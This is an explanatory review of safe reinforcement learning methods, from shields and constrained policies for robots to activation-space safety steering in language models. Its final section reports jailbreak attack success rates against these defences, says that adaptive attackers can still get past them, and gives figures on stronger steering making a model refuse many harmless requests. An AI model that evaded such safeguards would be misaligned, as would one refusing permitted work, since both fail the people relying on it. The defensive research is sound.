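The team compared its policies with four others on 28 simulated tasks from a standard collection for learning safely from recordings. The tasks cover driving (MetaDrive) and robots (Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym). Rewards are scaled relative to the lowest and highest results in the data, and a cost below 1 means that the average cost stayed under the limit. The reward-seeking policy met the limit on all 28 tasks and the conservative policy on 27. FISOR, a competing method that treats safety as a hard constraint during learning, had lower costs but got half the reward on MetaDrive, 0.36 against 0.72.

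Two years later, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with others on 26 of these tasks.

| Task collection | Reward, original test | Cost, original test | Reward, 2026 test | Cost, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 1.29 |
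| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

In the 2026 test, the method exceeded the limit on 11 of the 26 tasks. The tests used different limits, which explains part of the gap. Koirala and colleagues averaged over three limits per task. Keswani and colleagues used one, a total cost of 10 per episode in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. A cost of 8, for example, meets a limit of 10 (a score of 0.8) but exceeds a limit of 5 (a score of 1.6). Results also varied widely between training runs, and Keswani and colleagues were comparing the method with one of their own. Still, a policy whose safety comes from the data alone doesn't adapt to a stricter limit unless someone narrows the box or retrains the policy.

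Narrowing the range of latent codes may not be enough to make actions safer. FOCAL, the method from Keswani and colleagues, also decodes actions from a learned code. It decodes 16 sampled codes, discards the actions whose learned risk estimate is too high, and takes the most rewarding one left. As the sampling range narrowed around zero, the cost on a drone task rose from 0.80 to 1.26 and then 1.33, while the cost on a car task fell from 1.63 to 1.36 and then rose to 1.43. When the range depended on the estimated danger of each state, the cost fell to 0.58 on the drone task and 0.80 on the car task.

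The geometry of the code may explain why the centre isn't always safest. A number drawn from a standard bell curve falls between −0.25 and 0.25 about 20% of the time, but the chance that 32 independent numbers all do is less than one in a billion billion. If the codes follow the bell curve as intended, the decoder hardly ever receives a code from this central box during training. Its output there is an interpolation between examples, and a blend of two safe actions can be unsafe, as when a car that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right steers between the two.

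### When the decoder is imperfect

Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that the reward-seeking policy can raise the cost disproportionately. Its additional encoder searches for codes with high reward, and some codes earn a high reward only because the decoder maps them to unsafe actions. The search objective has no cost term to penalize such codes. The conservative policy draws codes at random, so it selects them only by chance.

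The team's theory does not rule this out. It assumes that the learned policy is within a distance ε₁ of the safe policy that the decoder represents, and that this safe policy is within ε₂ of the best one, where both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The cost can then exceed its limit by at most

2C / (1 − γ)² × ( √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2) )

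where C is the largest possible cost of one step and γ is the discount factor. With the γ of 0.99 from the experiments and a C of 1, the first factor is 20,000. If both divergences are a small 0.01, the bound allows an excess of about 2,800. The total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so the bound says nothing at that size. It becomes informative only when both divergences are around 0.00001 or less, and the method does not measure either.

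FOCAL's filter checks actions after the decoder, but the check is a learned estimate. Keswani and colleagues report that the filter classifies some unsafe actions as feasible, and they claim no guarantee for individual states.

### Generating every feasible action

A feasibility model is a program that takes a state and a proposed action and checks whether the action is allowed. If engineers have one, they can train a decoder on it instead of on recordings of the actions people or earlier policies took. Theile, Bernardini and colleagues (2024) call this approach action mapping in *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions*. A generator first learns to produce all feasible actions in any state, and a second policy then learns which of them serves the task.

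The generator takes the state and a code from a bounded space and returns an action. It is trained so that evenly spread codes produce actions spread evenly over everything the feasibility model allows. In each training step, it produces a batch of actions for one state. The method adds a little noise to them, checks each noisy version with the feasibility model, and estimates how crowded each part of the action space is. It then adjusts the generator to move actions towards feasible regions with too few of them and away from infeasible ones. This training does not use the robot, and a generator trained once can serve several tasks that share the same constraints.

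The second policy outputs a code, which the generator turns into an action. Ordinary trial-and-error learning treats the code as if it were the action. If the generator were perfect, every code would produce an allowed action, so the learning problem would have no constraint.

An aircraft may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but not fly through the middle. In the space of movements, the two routes are far apart, and a policy that learns by small changes has to cross the forbidden middle to switch between them. In the latent code, the two routes are next to each other, so a policy whose choices form a single cluster around the boundary between them will try both.

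This adjacency also causes the remaining errors. The generator is a continuous function, so as the code moves from the left-hand set to the right-hand set, the action has to pass through the gap between them. In a test that required curved paths around obstacles, 254 of 256 generated paths were feasible, and the two failures probably came from such a transition. More paths failed on a map with four separate sets of feasible paths. In simulated grasping, the generator learned from a model trained to imitate the feasibility check, and 89.5% of its grasps succeeded on average across five shapes. The success rate was 70.4% on a box, the one shape missing from the training data.

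A failure rate of two in 256 is low for a generator but high for a safety constraint. A policy that picked codes at random on that map would have about a 54% chance of at least one infeasible path in 100 independent decisions. A trained policy doesn't pick at random. In the later experiments by Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, a violation ended the episode and all further reward, which gave the second policy a reason to avoid codes that decode badly. Koirala's reward-seeking encoder got no feedback on the outcomes of its own choices, so it had no such correction.

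### Results of action mapping

The later paper tested the complete method on two simulated tasks, with three training runs for each configuration. In the first, an arm with seven joints had to reach a target position among up to 20 spherical obstacles. The feasibility model was exact for this simplified arm, which has no inertia, so it can stop instantly. Action mapping learned much faster than the methods without a feasibility model, reached a higher reward, and broke the constraints less often than projection, which replaces each infeasible action with the nearest feasible one. It still broke them sometimes, but adding a rule that replaces any infeasible action with no movement stopped the violations and raised the reward further.

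In the second task, an aircraft that cannot stop had to collect ten targets among 30 obstacles. The feasibility model was only approximate, since it checked 64 points along each proposed curve and looked about two decisions ahead. A standard method without a feasibility model ended every episode by breaking a constraint. Projection did better because it pushed the aircraft around obstacles as the aircraft headed straight for a target. Action mapping did best. Its performance improved a second time between 5 and 10 million steps, which Theile and colleagues attribute to the second policy learning to include the obstacles in its plans. With only four points along each curve, action mapping was barely better than the standard method, and using more than 32 points made little difference.

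Action mapping is faster than projection. On the arm, the plain policy took 0.87 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, action mapping took 1.45 and projection took 7.17. Projection has to search for the nearest feasible action every time, while action mapping only runs one more network.

The method is meant to impose a hard limit, but it only strongly favors actions that satisfy the constraint, and the paper states that it gives no strict safety guarantee. How well it works depends on the feasibility model, which in both tasks used explicit positions, joint angles and obstacle shapes. The method learned its representation of actions using a constraint that had already been specified.

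### Layers that each enforce one rule

If the rule is explicit, the decoder does not have to be learned. A normalizing flow is a chain of reversible functions, called layers, that turns random numbers from a simple distribution into numbers from a more complicated one. In a constrained normalizing-flow policy, engineers build some of these layers by hand so that each enforces one known rule. A learned network outputs a number, and the layers transform it into an allowed action.

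The cart is again one metre from the wall, moving at 1 metre per second and choosing an acceleration every half second. Three rules limit that acceleration. The motor and brakes can deliver between −2 and 2 metres per second squared. The speed must stay below 1.5 metres per second, which allows an acceleration of at most 1. The cart must also still be able to stop in time after the next half second, which, with V = d − 0.1 − v²/4, allows at most about 0.38.

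The first layer squeezes any proposal into the range from −2 to 2. The second rescales that range to run from −2 to 1, and the third rescales that to run from −2 to 0.38. A proposal that comes out of the first layer as 1 becomes 0.25 after the second and about −0.22 after the third. The final action satisfies all three rules whatever the network proposes.

An engineer can see from this chain that the speed rule reduced the acceleration by 0.75 and the wall rule reduced it by another 0.47. If the cart seems too cautious, the engineer can find the layer responsible and check its formula. No one can inspect a decoder trained on 32 numbers with no assigned meanings this way.

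Rescaling also suits learning better than cutting off excessive values, because many learning methods require the probability of each action. Theile, Bernardini and colleagues note that projection concentrates actions on the border of the feasible set, which distorts these probabilities. A reversible layer only stretches or compresses the distribution by a known factor, here 0.75 for the speed rule and about 0.79 for the wall rule.

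Here "constrained" means a hard limit that holds throughout training and that no decoder error can loosen. The limit is only as good as the numbers in its formulas. If the measured gap is 20 centimetres too large, the third layer still strictly enforces the wrong range. Separate sets of allowed actions are also a problem, because a continuous, reversible chain cannot split one range into two. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, the engineer has to pick a side beforehand or use a different construction.

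The larger requirement is a formula for each rule. The wall layer needs the gap in metres, the speed in metres per second and the strength of the brakes. Engineers have no such formula for the open bag of sweets, so they can't build the layer. The recordings-based code of Koirala and colleagues would still work there, since it needs only a cost for each recorded step, but it would produce a tendency to avoid spills, whereas the flow sets a limit.

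## Keeping the constraint outside the network

The wall rule in the last example has a formula in metres and seconds, so engineers can also enforce it without changing the policy, by putting the formula into a separate component called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build a shield automatically for an agent that learns by trial and error.

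### From a rule to a shield

A shield starts from an explicit rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate both with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy, but it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. Engineers write this rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".

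The model gives ranges instead of exact flows. Between 0 and 1 litre leaves the tank each second, and between 1 and 2 litres enter while the valve is open. The model omits the heater because heating cannot break the rule. A model for a shield can therefore be much simpler than a model for choosing good actions.

A program then treats the rule and the model as a game against the worst possible flows. It finds every state from which the controller can keep the rule forever, whatever flows occur within the ranges, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of this set. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres could flow in and none out, so the level could reach the 100-litre limit. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank within three seconds, so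 the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way blocks an action only if the model allows some course of events afterwards that would break the rule whatever the agent did. This guarantee holds only while the tank behaves as the model allows. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second, which the model rules out, the guarantee no longer applies.

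Engineers can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of allowed actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one. A shield placed after the agent also works with a policy already trained without one. It has to stay on, because an agent whose forbidden actions are always corrected may never learn to avoid them.

### A stopping distance

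A shield for a cart rolling towards a wall needs only one physics formula. The rule here is that the cart must not hit the wall, without the 10 centimetres of clearance used earlier. At speed v, the cart again needs v²/4 metres to stop, which is 1 metre at 2 metres per second. A computer checks the cart every tenth of a second, during which it travels 0.2 metres at that speed.

When the cart is 1.2 metres from the wall, the policy outputs "keep rolling". The cart will be 1.0 metre from the wall at the next check, which is just enough distance to stop, so the shield allows the action. At that check the policy outputs "keep rolling" again. This would leave 0.8 metres, so the shield overrides the action and brakes, and the cart comes to rest at the wall.

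To do this, the shield needs named variables, here the gap and the speed, and a model of the motion or at least a bound on it. Here the bound is that the brakes deliver at least 2 metres per second squared. If worn brakes deliver only 1.6, the cart needs 1.25 metres to stop and hits the wall even though the shield has applied its formula correctly.

Finally, the shield depends on an accurate measurement of the state. Suppose a camera measures the gap to the wall and overstates it by 0.3 metres. When the cart is 1.2 metres from the wall, the shield receives a gap of 1.5 metres and allows the cart to roll. At the next check it receives 1.3 metres and allows it again. It blocks rolling only when the reading is 1.1 metres, when the true gap is 0.8 metres. The cart then brakes as hard as it can but still hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second.

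### When a network measures the state

Alshiekh and colleagues avoided this problem by working in simulation. One of their agents played the game Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent received only images of the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. The shielded agent scored as well as the unshielded one and never broke the two rules for when the submarine had to surface and when it was not allowed to.

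A physical robot cannot read its speed or its distance to a glass from a simulator. A wheel sensor can measure the speed, but a trained network usually has to estimate the distance from camera images. The shield therefore still depends on getting physical quantities out of a learned representation, which is difficult.

The problem returns in a milder form, because the network's output now has a name and a unit. An engineer can park the cart at known distances, compare the readings with a tape measure and record the errors. The engineer can then make the shield subtract the largest expected error from every reading. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the shield treats a reading of 1.5 as 1.2 and a reading of 1.3 as 1.0, and brakes in time.

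The margin makes the shield brake earlier than necessary whenever the camera is right. It also has to cover errors in measured speed, which grow when the shield squares the speed to calculate stopping distance. If the measured speed is 2 metres per second but may be too low by 0.2, the cart could need 1.21 metres to stop and could cover 0.22 metres before the next check. Adding the 0.3 metres for the camera gives 1.73 metres, so the shield has to brake about half a metre earlier than it would with perfect measurements.

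Errors in speed can easily be larger than this if the speed also comes from the camera. Suppose each position reading can be off by 2 centimetres in either direction, and the shield calculates speed from two readings taken a tenth of a second apart. The speed can then be off by 0.4 metres per second. A cart moving at 2 metres per second might appear to move at 1.6, and the shield would then calculate a stopping distance of 0.64 metres instead of 1.

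Control theorists have built the same allowance into control barrier functions. A measurement-robust barrier filter accepts an action only if the barrier condition holds by a margin that grows with the possible measurement error and the size of the action. Wu and colleagues' drone filter, which checked every state consistent with the sensor readings, follows the same principle in latent space.

Conformal calibration can set the margin from recorded errors. At a level of 5% and ten checks a second, it still permits an error larger than the margin every two seconds on average. The next check could correct most of these before they did harm, but not one that occurs at the last moment when the cart can still stop.

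No margin helps if the network misses the glass altogether, because the shield then checks each action against a scene with no glass in it and approves a movement that knocks the glass over. A shield also can't account for something the network has no category for, such as a puddle when the engineers listed only solid obstacles.

In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a system that pairs learned embeddings (latents) with explicit lists of objects and road features. A separate checker uses the lists to test the planned path. The planner can use details that the lists omit, while the checker works with quantities that engineers can compare with the real street. However, the checker can't account for a pedestrian who is missing from the lists.

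### Shields based on probabilities

The game behind a classical shield is solved for the worst case the model allows, which is too strict for some machines. If the cart's brakes fail once in ten thousand attempts, failure is always possible, so a classical shield would never let the cart move. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the chance of eventually breaking the rule stays below a limit. To build one, engineers must supply the probability of each outcome, whereas a classical shield needs only the range of outcomes.

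*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tested a shield of this kind, ProbShield, on four small games with known probabilities. ProbShield reached the required safety level in three. In the fourth, it kept the rule with a probability of 98.5%, just short of the required 99%.

Engineers usually want a limit on the risk of a whole run, but a shield checks one action at a time. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore give each step a share of the total risk and require that the shares add up to no more than the total. If a 1,000-step run is allowed a 5% chance of failure, equal shares allow 0.005% per step. This is often too cautious, so their shield calculates how much risk each step has used and passes the rest on to later steps.

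### Shields that learn their model

Writing the model is often the hardest part of building a shield. If the agent trains in a simulator, the shield can run the simulator ahead and doesn't need a separate model. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) replaces the hand-written model with a world model learned from experience, in a method called latent shielding. This is not a shield in the strict sense, because it relies on a learned encoder and learned dynamics, as later latent safety filters do.

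Their agent learns a world model that also predicts whether each latent state breaks the rule. Before each action, the shield imagines several possible futures in latent space. If the share that breaks the rule exceeds a threshold, the shield checks other actions until one appears safe. The agent starts training without the shield, because an untrained classifier might label everything unsafe and prevent the agent from collecting the experience that would correct it.

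In a simple grid world with dangerous squares, shown to the agent as images, latent shielding reduced violations from 2.25 to 0.30 per episode of 500 steps. When each episode had a new grid, violations fell from 33.7 to 4.5. Agents shielded using the true simulator had no violations in either case but earned less reward. During training on changing grids, latent shielding hardly helped. There were about 14,000 violations with it and 15,300 without it, since the agent has to enter dangerous squares to learn what they look like.

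He and colleagues write that safety in the true environment "is not guaranteed" and depends on how faithfully the model captures its dynamics. They say one advantage over methods without a model is that when the shield overrides an action, an engineer can decode the imagined latents into pictures and look at the failure that caused the intervention. The engineer doesn't need to know what any coordinate means, although the pictures show only the model's prediction.

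The number of imagined steps matters too. Suppose the cart moves at 2 metres per second and its shield looks four steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. The shield first predicts a collision when the wall is 0.8 metres away, but the cart needs a metre to stop. A classical shield doesn't have this weakness, because its set of safe states accounts for everything that can happen later.

Approximate model-based shielding adds a learned backup policy and a statistical guarantee. In Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, the shield imagines many futures under the task policy and hands control to the backup if too many of them break the rule. The guarantee states how many futures are enough to estimate the risk over the next n steps to within an error ε. It requires the learned model to be close to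 the true dynamics in every state:

Kullback–Leibler divergence ≤ ε² / (2n²)

For 30 steps and an error of 0.1, the divergence can be at most about 0.0000056. If the cart's next position varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the model has the right spread but a slightly wrong centre, the centre can be off by only 0.03 millimetres. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the condition is strong, and suggest it may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety.

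For camera images, the proof also assumes that the latent contains everything past observations reveal about the physical state. The planner's latent in Mootz and colleagues' maze would not meet this assumption, because it had lost information about the movable block.

In a simulated task where a small robot drives to a goal among hazards, the shield had 9,354 violations over a million training steps, compared with 24,996 for a baseline that only adjusted a penalty for violations. The shield's average reward was lower, at 17.3 compared with 19.2. The shield also needed a penalty of its own. Without one, the task policy kept steering into a hazard while the backup kept braking, and the robot couldn't get past it.

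### A recovery-based shield

RECREG, which Goodall and Belardinelli published in October 2026, trains a backup policy to keep the chance of ever breaking the rule as low as possible. The shield allows an action if taking it once and then following the backup keeps the risk within the share for that step. The 2024 method checks whether the task policy is likely to break the rule soon. Because RECREG instead checks whether the backup could still avoid breaking the rule, risky plans for later steps do not block a harmless action now.

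One version of RECREG uses known probabilities, another estimates them by counting what happened in each state, and a third learns the risk directly without a model. The table compares them on a small Pacman game with a required safety probability of 99%.

| Method | Source of the game's probabilities | Probability of keeping the rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbShield | Known | 99.3% | 0.97 |
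| RECREG, exact | Known | 99.7% | 1.00 |
| RECREG, model-based | Estimated by counting | 98.4% | 0.06 |
| RECREG, model-free | None used | 89.4% | 0.91 |
| No shield | None used | 39.6% | 0.99 |

The exact version was almost perfect on both measures. The model-based version stayed nearly as safe only by collecting almost no reward, and the model-free version broke the rule in about one run in ten. The model-free version met the required level in five of nine small games. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the shortfalls mainly to larger games, where estimating the risks and exploring every state are harder.

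The proof that the learned versions eventually reach the required level assumes that the agent repeatedly visits every combination of state and action. This is possible in a game with a few thousand states, but a robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice. For images, the team therefore uses a world model and simulates futures in its latent space, as in the 2024 method.

On the same task with a small robot among hazards, this version reduced the violation rate from 0.056 without a shield to 0.005, and the reward fell from 22.2 to 17.3. The 2024 method did about as well, with a rate of 0.004 and a reward of 16.7. RECREG's theoretical advantage therefore made little difference once a neural network supplied the model. The theorem about shares of risk also gives no protection here, because the 1% risk allowed at each step adds up to 10 over an episode of 1,000 steps, and a probability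 can never exceed 1.

The image-based RECREG also played Seaquest, where one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield lowered the violation rate for this rule from 0.0018 to 0.00025 without reducing the score. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allowed no violations of its own Seaquest rules, but took its measurements from the simulator.

### Hard limits on the outputs of large robot policies

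A large robot policy takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces motor commands. Its latent may contain thousands of unnamed numbers, but its output is joint angles or hand positions, which have names and units. Sensors in the joints also measure the arm's posture precisely. Limits on the robot's body therefore avoid most of the measurement problem, and engineers can apply them to the output of any policy.

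Training on good examples is not enough to keep a policy within its constraints. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two large policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on demonstrations that all stayed within certain joint limits. In the simulator used for training, π0.5 obeyed the limits in only 51% of steps and Fast-WAM in 23%. These results are less alarming than they sound, because the team set the limits at the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations. A joint that moved slightly further than in any demonstration counted as a violation even if nothing was in its way. Still, the results show that a policy can leave the range of its training data even on a familiar task.

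Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, place a safety layer called ATACOM behind the large robot policy Octo. For each rule, the layer keeps track of the room that is left. Suppose a robot's mallet must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre line of an air hockey table. If y is its distance from the line and μ the remaining room, then

y + μ = 0.5

The layer permits only movements that keep this equation true, a set called the null space, so every centimetre the mallet moves towards the edge reduces the remaining room, μ, by a centimetre. The layer also makes the mallet approach more slowly as μ shrinks. If μ may fall by at most 2μ per second, the mallet can approach the edge at up to 0.8 metres per second with 0.4 metres left, but only 0.1 metres per second with 5 centimetres left. It never crosses the edge, a guarantee similar to that of a control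 barrier function.

In simulated air hockey, Octo often hit its surroundings without the layer but not with it. The layer needed the system's state, a model of its motion, and hand-written constraints. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), a later paper on the same layer, argues that providing these is better than collecting more data. A policy that only imitates demonstrations has no formal safety guarantee, and it could need an unreasonable number of further demonstrations to learn a constraint that was never specified.

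ActSafeGuard builds the limit into the way the policy generates a movement. Policies such as π0.5 start from random numbers and turn them into a plan for the next several movements through a series of small changes. ActSafeGuard starts from random numbers within the limits and multiplies each change by a factor s:

s = min( 1, room left / room the change would use )

If a joint has a limit of 1.0 radian, the draft plan has it at 0.8, and the next change would add 0.5, then the scaling factor s is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The method shrinks the whole change to 40%, so the joint ends exactly at its limit. When several limits apply, the tightest one sets s. Every draft, including the finished plan, stays within the limits.

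Ma and colleagues compared this with two common corrections added to the finished policy. Clipping cuts off excessive values at the end, and projection moves each draft to the nearest allowed one. All three methods kept every step within the limits on joint position and speed, so the comparison is about how often the robots still completed their tasks.

| | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within the limits, no safeguard | 48% | 20% |
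| Task success, no safeguard | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Task success, projection | 76.3% | 75.5% |
| Task success, clipping | 76.8% | 81.8% |
| Task success, ActSafeGuard | 81.5% | 83.0% |

It is therefore easy to guarantee that movements stay within the limits, and even simple clipping lowers success only slightly. ActSafeGuard's advantage comes from using the same shrinking step during training, where the policy learns to steer along a limit instead of pushing against it. Keeping the step but blocking the learning signal that passes through s cut success at placing a shoe from 98% to 3%, although every movement still obeyed the limits. For placing a cup with position limits alone, the same change lowered success only from 97% to 95%.

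Ma and colleagues tested ActSafeGuard on a physical robot, running five trials for each of two tasks. In one, the arm had to guide a ball along a track with a magnetic wand while keeping its hand inside an L-shaped corridor. ActSafeGuard succeeded in all five trials and the unprotected policy in four. People still have to specify the limits, and limits on the arm's joints don't protect a glass on the table unless a sensor detects where the glass is. Ma and colleagues leave the discovery of constraints from perception to future work.

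### Safe actions that lead to a dead end

Checking one movement at a time can also allow a movement that makes a later violation unavoidable, such as letting the cart roll past the point where it can still stop. A classical shield avoids this by blocking actions that would take the cart out of a set of safe states. However, it doesn't ensure that the cart completes its task, because a cart that parks in front of the wall and never moves again also satisfies the constraint.

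Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, argue that a robot should therefore judge an action by whether it can still finish the task safely afterwards. In its simplest form, without extra weights for reward and cost, their ideal rule scores each candidate action a as

score(a) = π(a) × Z(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to the action and Z(a) is the probability that the same policy goes on to complete the task safely. Suppose a robot can squeeze through a narrow gap or go round a table. The next movement is harmless either way, and the policy prefers the gap by 70% to 30%. From the gap it would finish safely 10% of the time, and from the other route 80%. The scores are 0.07 and 0.24, so the robot should go round the table. An action with a Z of zero is a dead end, however safe the next movement looks.

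Z depends on the policy, so a dead end for one robot may be passable for another with a better policy. It also depends on what the world does next, so calculating it exactly would mean following every possible future. Nguyen and colleagues approximate Z with a method that works on a finished policy. When an alarm flags an action, the method ranks a few alternatives using the policy's preference, the predicted safety of the next movements and an estimate of what remains possible.

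In six settings of a simulated household benchmark, this lowered the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%. Task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. In one episode that the team selected, a robot had to find an apple. The original policy failed with a safety cost of 23, and a method that considered only the next movements gave up early with a cost of 3. The new method reached the apple with a cost of 11, so ranking by safety cost alone would have favored the method that gave up.

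The method reduces cost on average but does not enforce a hard limit. If the alarm does not react to an action that leads to a dead end, the robot carries it out without comparing alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version that simulates possible futures before choosing an action. On a simulated Fetch robot, this version completed tasks safely more often and reduced the cost further, but they point out that the simulations take a lot of computation and are only as reliable as the model that produces them.

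## Constraints in the activation space of language models

Language models also act on a latent representation. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama2-7B and 1,536 in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. In a robot's control loop, the text so far would correspond to the observation, the activation to the latent and the next token to the action. Several research groups treat safe behaviour as a region in activation space and try to keep the model's activations inside that region as it generates text.

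A language model has the whole text, so it doesn't have the robot's problem of a missing sensor. But nobody has a formula for harmful text, so the region has to be learned from labelled examples.

### The safety polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, build the region from flat boundaries. A small added network, the concept encoder, turns the activation at one layer into a list of features f. Each constraint k is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary:

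w_k · f ≤ c_k

Training sets the weights w_k and limits c_k to place safe examples inside every half-space and each unsafe example outside at least one. The safe set, where all the constraints hold, is a polytope, and its flat sides are called facets.

Suppose there are two features and two constraints, f1 ≤ 2 and f1 + f2 ≤ 3. A text with features (1, 1) satisfies both constraints, while one with features (2.5, 1) breaks both, and the smallest correction lowers f1 by 0.5. The method checks the constraints before every new token. If the activation is outside the polytope, the region where all constraints hold, a short numerical search looks for a nearby activation that satisfies them, and the model's remaining layers continue from there. Otherwise, the activation is left unchanged.

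Chen and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and methods for getting models to answer them. Across nine attack methods, the polytope cut the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, hardly changed.

Two further results make the success on Ministral less clear. Chen and colleagues also tried refusing every request that the polytope classified as unsafe, and Ministral's exam score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. The polytope must have placed many harmless exam questions outside the safe region, and steering preserved the exam score only because the corrections seldom changed the answer. They also report that steering made Ministral's output incoherent under many attacks. Incoherent answers are useless to an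 attacker, so they can lower the attack success rate even when the model hasn't responded sensibly.

### What single facets respond to

The training labels recorded only whether a text was safe, so the team tested whether the facets had still specialised in particular kinds of harm. They ran the polytope on BeaverTails, a set of 330,000 sentences in 14 categories of harm, and measured how much information each facet's violations gave about each category. Without the concept encoder, facet 36 was strongly related to eight categories, whereas with the encoder, strong relations more often linked a facet to only one category.

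The team then hid the context around alarming words in sentences about child abuse and measured how much each facet's output changed. One facet reacted almost only to kidnapping, another mainly to sexual content and a third mainly to bullying. These results suggest that a person can label some facets by rough subject, but they do not establish that a facet separates a kidnapper's request from a news report about a kidnapping.

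The facets also specialise only partly. Even with the encoder, facet 45 had at least three-quarters of the highest score in eight of the 14 categories, and many other facets stayed inactive during training, so an auditor could not read this polytope as a list of 14 rules.

### Barriers for text

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replace the flat boundaries with curved ones. Small neural networks learn barrier functions that are positive for activations from safe answers and negative for activations from unsafe ones. As with a robot's control barrier function, the method limits how the barrier value may change from step to step. It treats the change in the activation from one token to the next as a velocity u. When the barrier value b is negative, it replaces u with the closest velocity that satisfies

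∇b · u ≥ −α b

where ∇b is the slope of the barrier and α sets the strength of the correction. If b is −2 and α is 0.01, b has to rise by at least 0.02 per token. Suppose the next token would have lowered b by 1. The correction cancels that drop and adds the small rise.

Tran and colleagues prove that this condition moves an unsafe activation back towards the safe region, but at the guaranteed rate, halving a violation takes about 69 tokens when α is 0.01. The proof also treats each change in the activation as small and smooth, although consecutive words can be quite different.

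The method can combine several barriers into one:

B = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κ b₁) + e^(−κ b₂) + ... )

B is never higher than the lowest of the individual barriers, so a positive B means every constraint holds. For barrier values of 0.3 and 0.1 and a κ of 10, B is about 0.087. The team trained 14 barriers on different categories of harm and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B, which gave harmful answers to 22.8% of test prompts without barriers. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

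The paper also retested the polytope, which makes a comparison possible. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Polytope, original test | Polytope, retest | Barriers, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% → 0.3% | 6.1% → 6.9% | 6.1% → 1.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% → 3.3% | 51.2% → 23.9% | 51.2% → 0.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 11.8% | 23.9% → 5.4% | 23.9% → 0.7% |

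The polytope did much worse in the retest on two of the three models and did not help Llama2-7B at all. This may be partly because the retest used harmful requests absent from the training data, whereas Chen and colleagues held out a fifth of the attack texts. Tran and colleagues were also comparing a rival method with their own. Still, a region fitted to one set of attacks may not work against others.

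The two papers also disagree about why steering works. Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary neural classifier of the same size recognised unsafe text slightly better than the polytope but steered worse, and they attributed the polytope's better steering to its geometry. Tran and colleagues steered better with neural networks than with the polytope. Their networks used a different training objective and correction, so the polytope's flat facets do not seem essential.

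### The price of a stronger correction

Tran and colleagues measured the side effects of steering Qwen2-1.5B at different values of α. They used XSTest to count how often the model refused harmless requests, and tested it on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Strength α | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
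| 0.01 | 0.7% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

At the setting the team recommends, the model refused few extra requests and kept its general knowledge, but its mathematics score fell by almost half. The paper describes the method as preserving ability, which is fair for the other three models but not for this one. The polytope and two simpler steering methods lowered the mathematics score to nearly the same level, so the cause may be something they share rather than the barriers.

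Attackers who adapt to such a defence can still get past it, and how often they succeed varies widely between models.

### What the guarantee covers

Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to activations, not to the generated text, and only as far as the learned barriers capture the intended meaning of safety. The same gap exists in robotics between a robot's latent state and the physical world. Chen and colleagues' polytope classified between 84% and 91% of test examples correctly. Some unsafe texts therefore had activations inside the safe region, unless every error was a false alarm.

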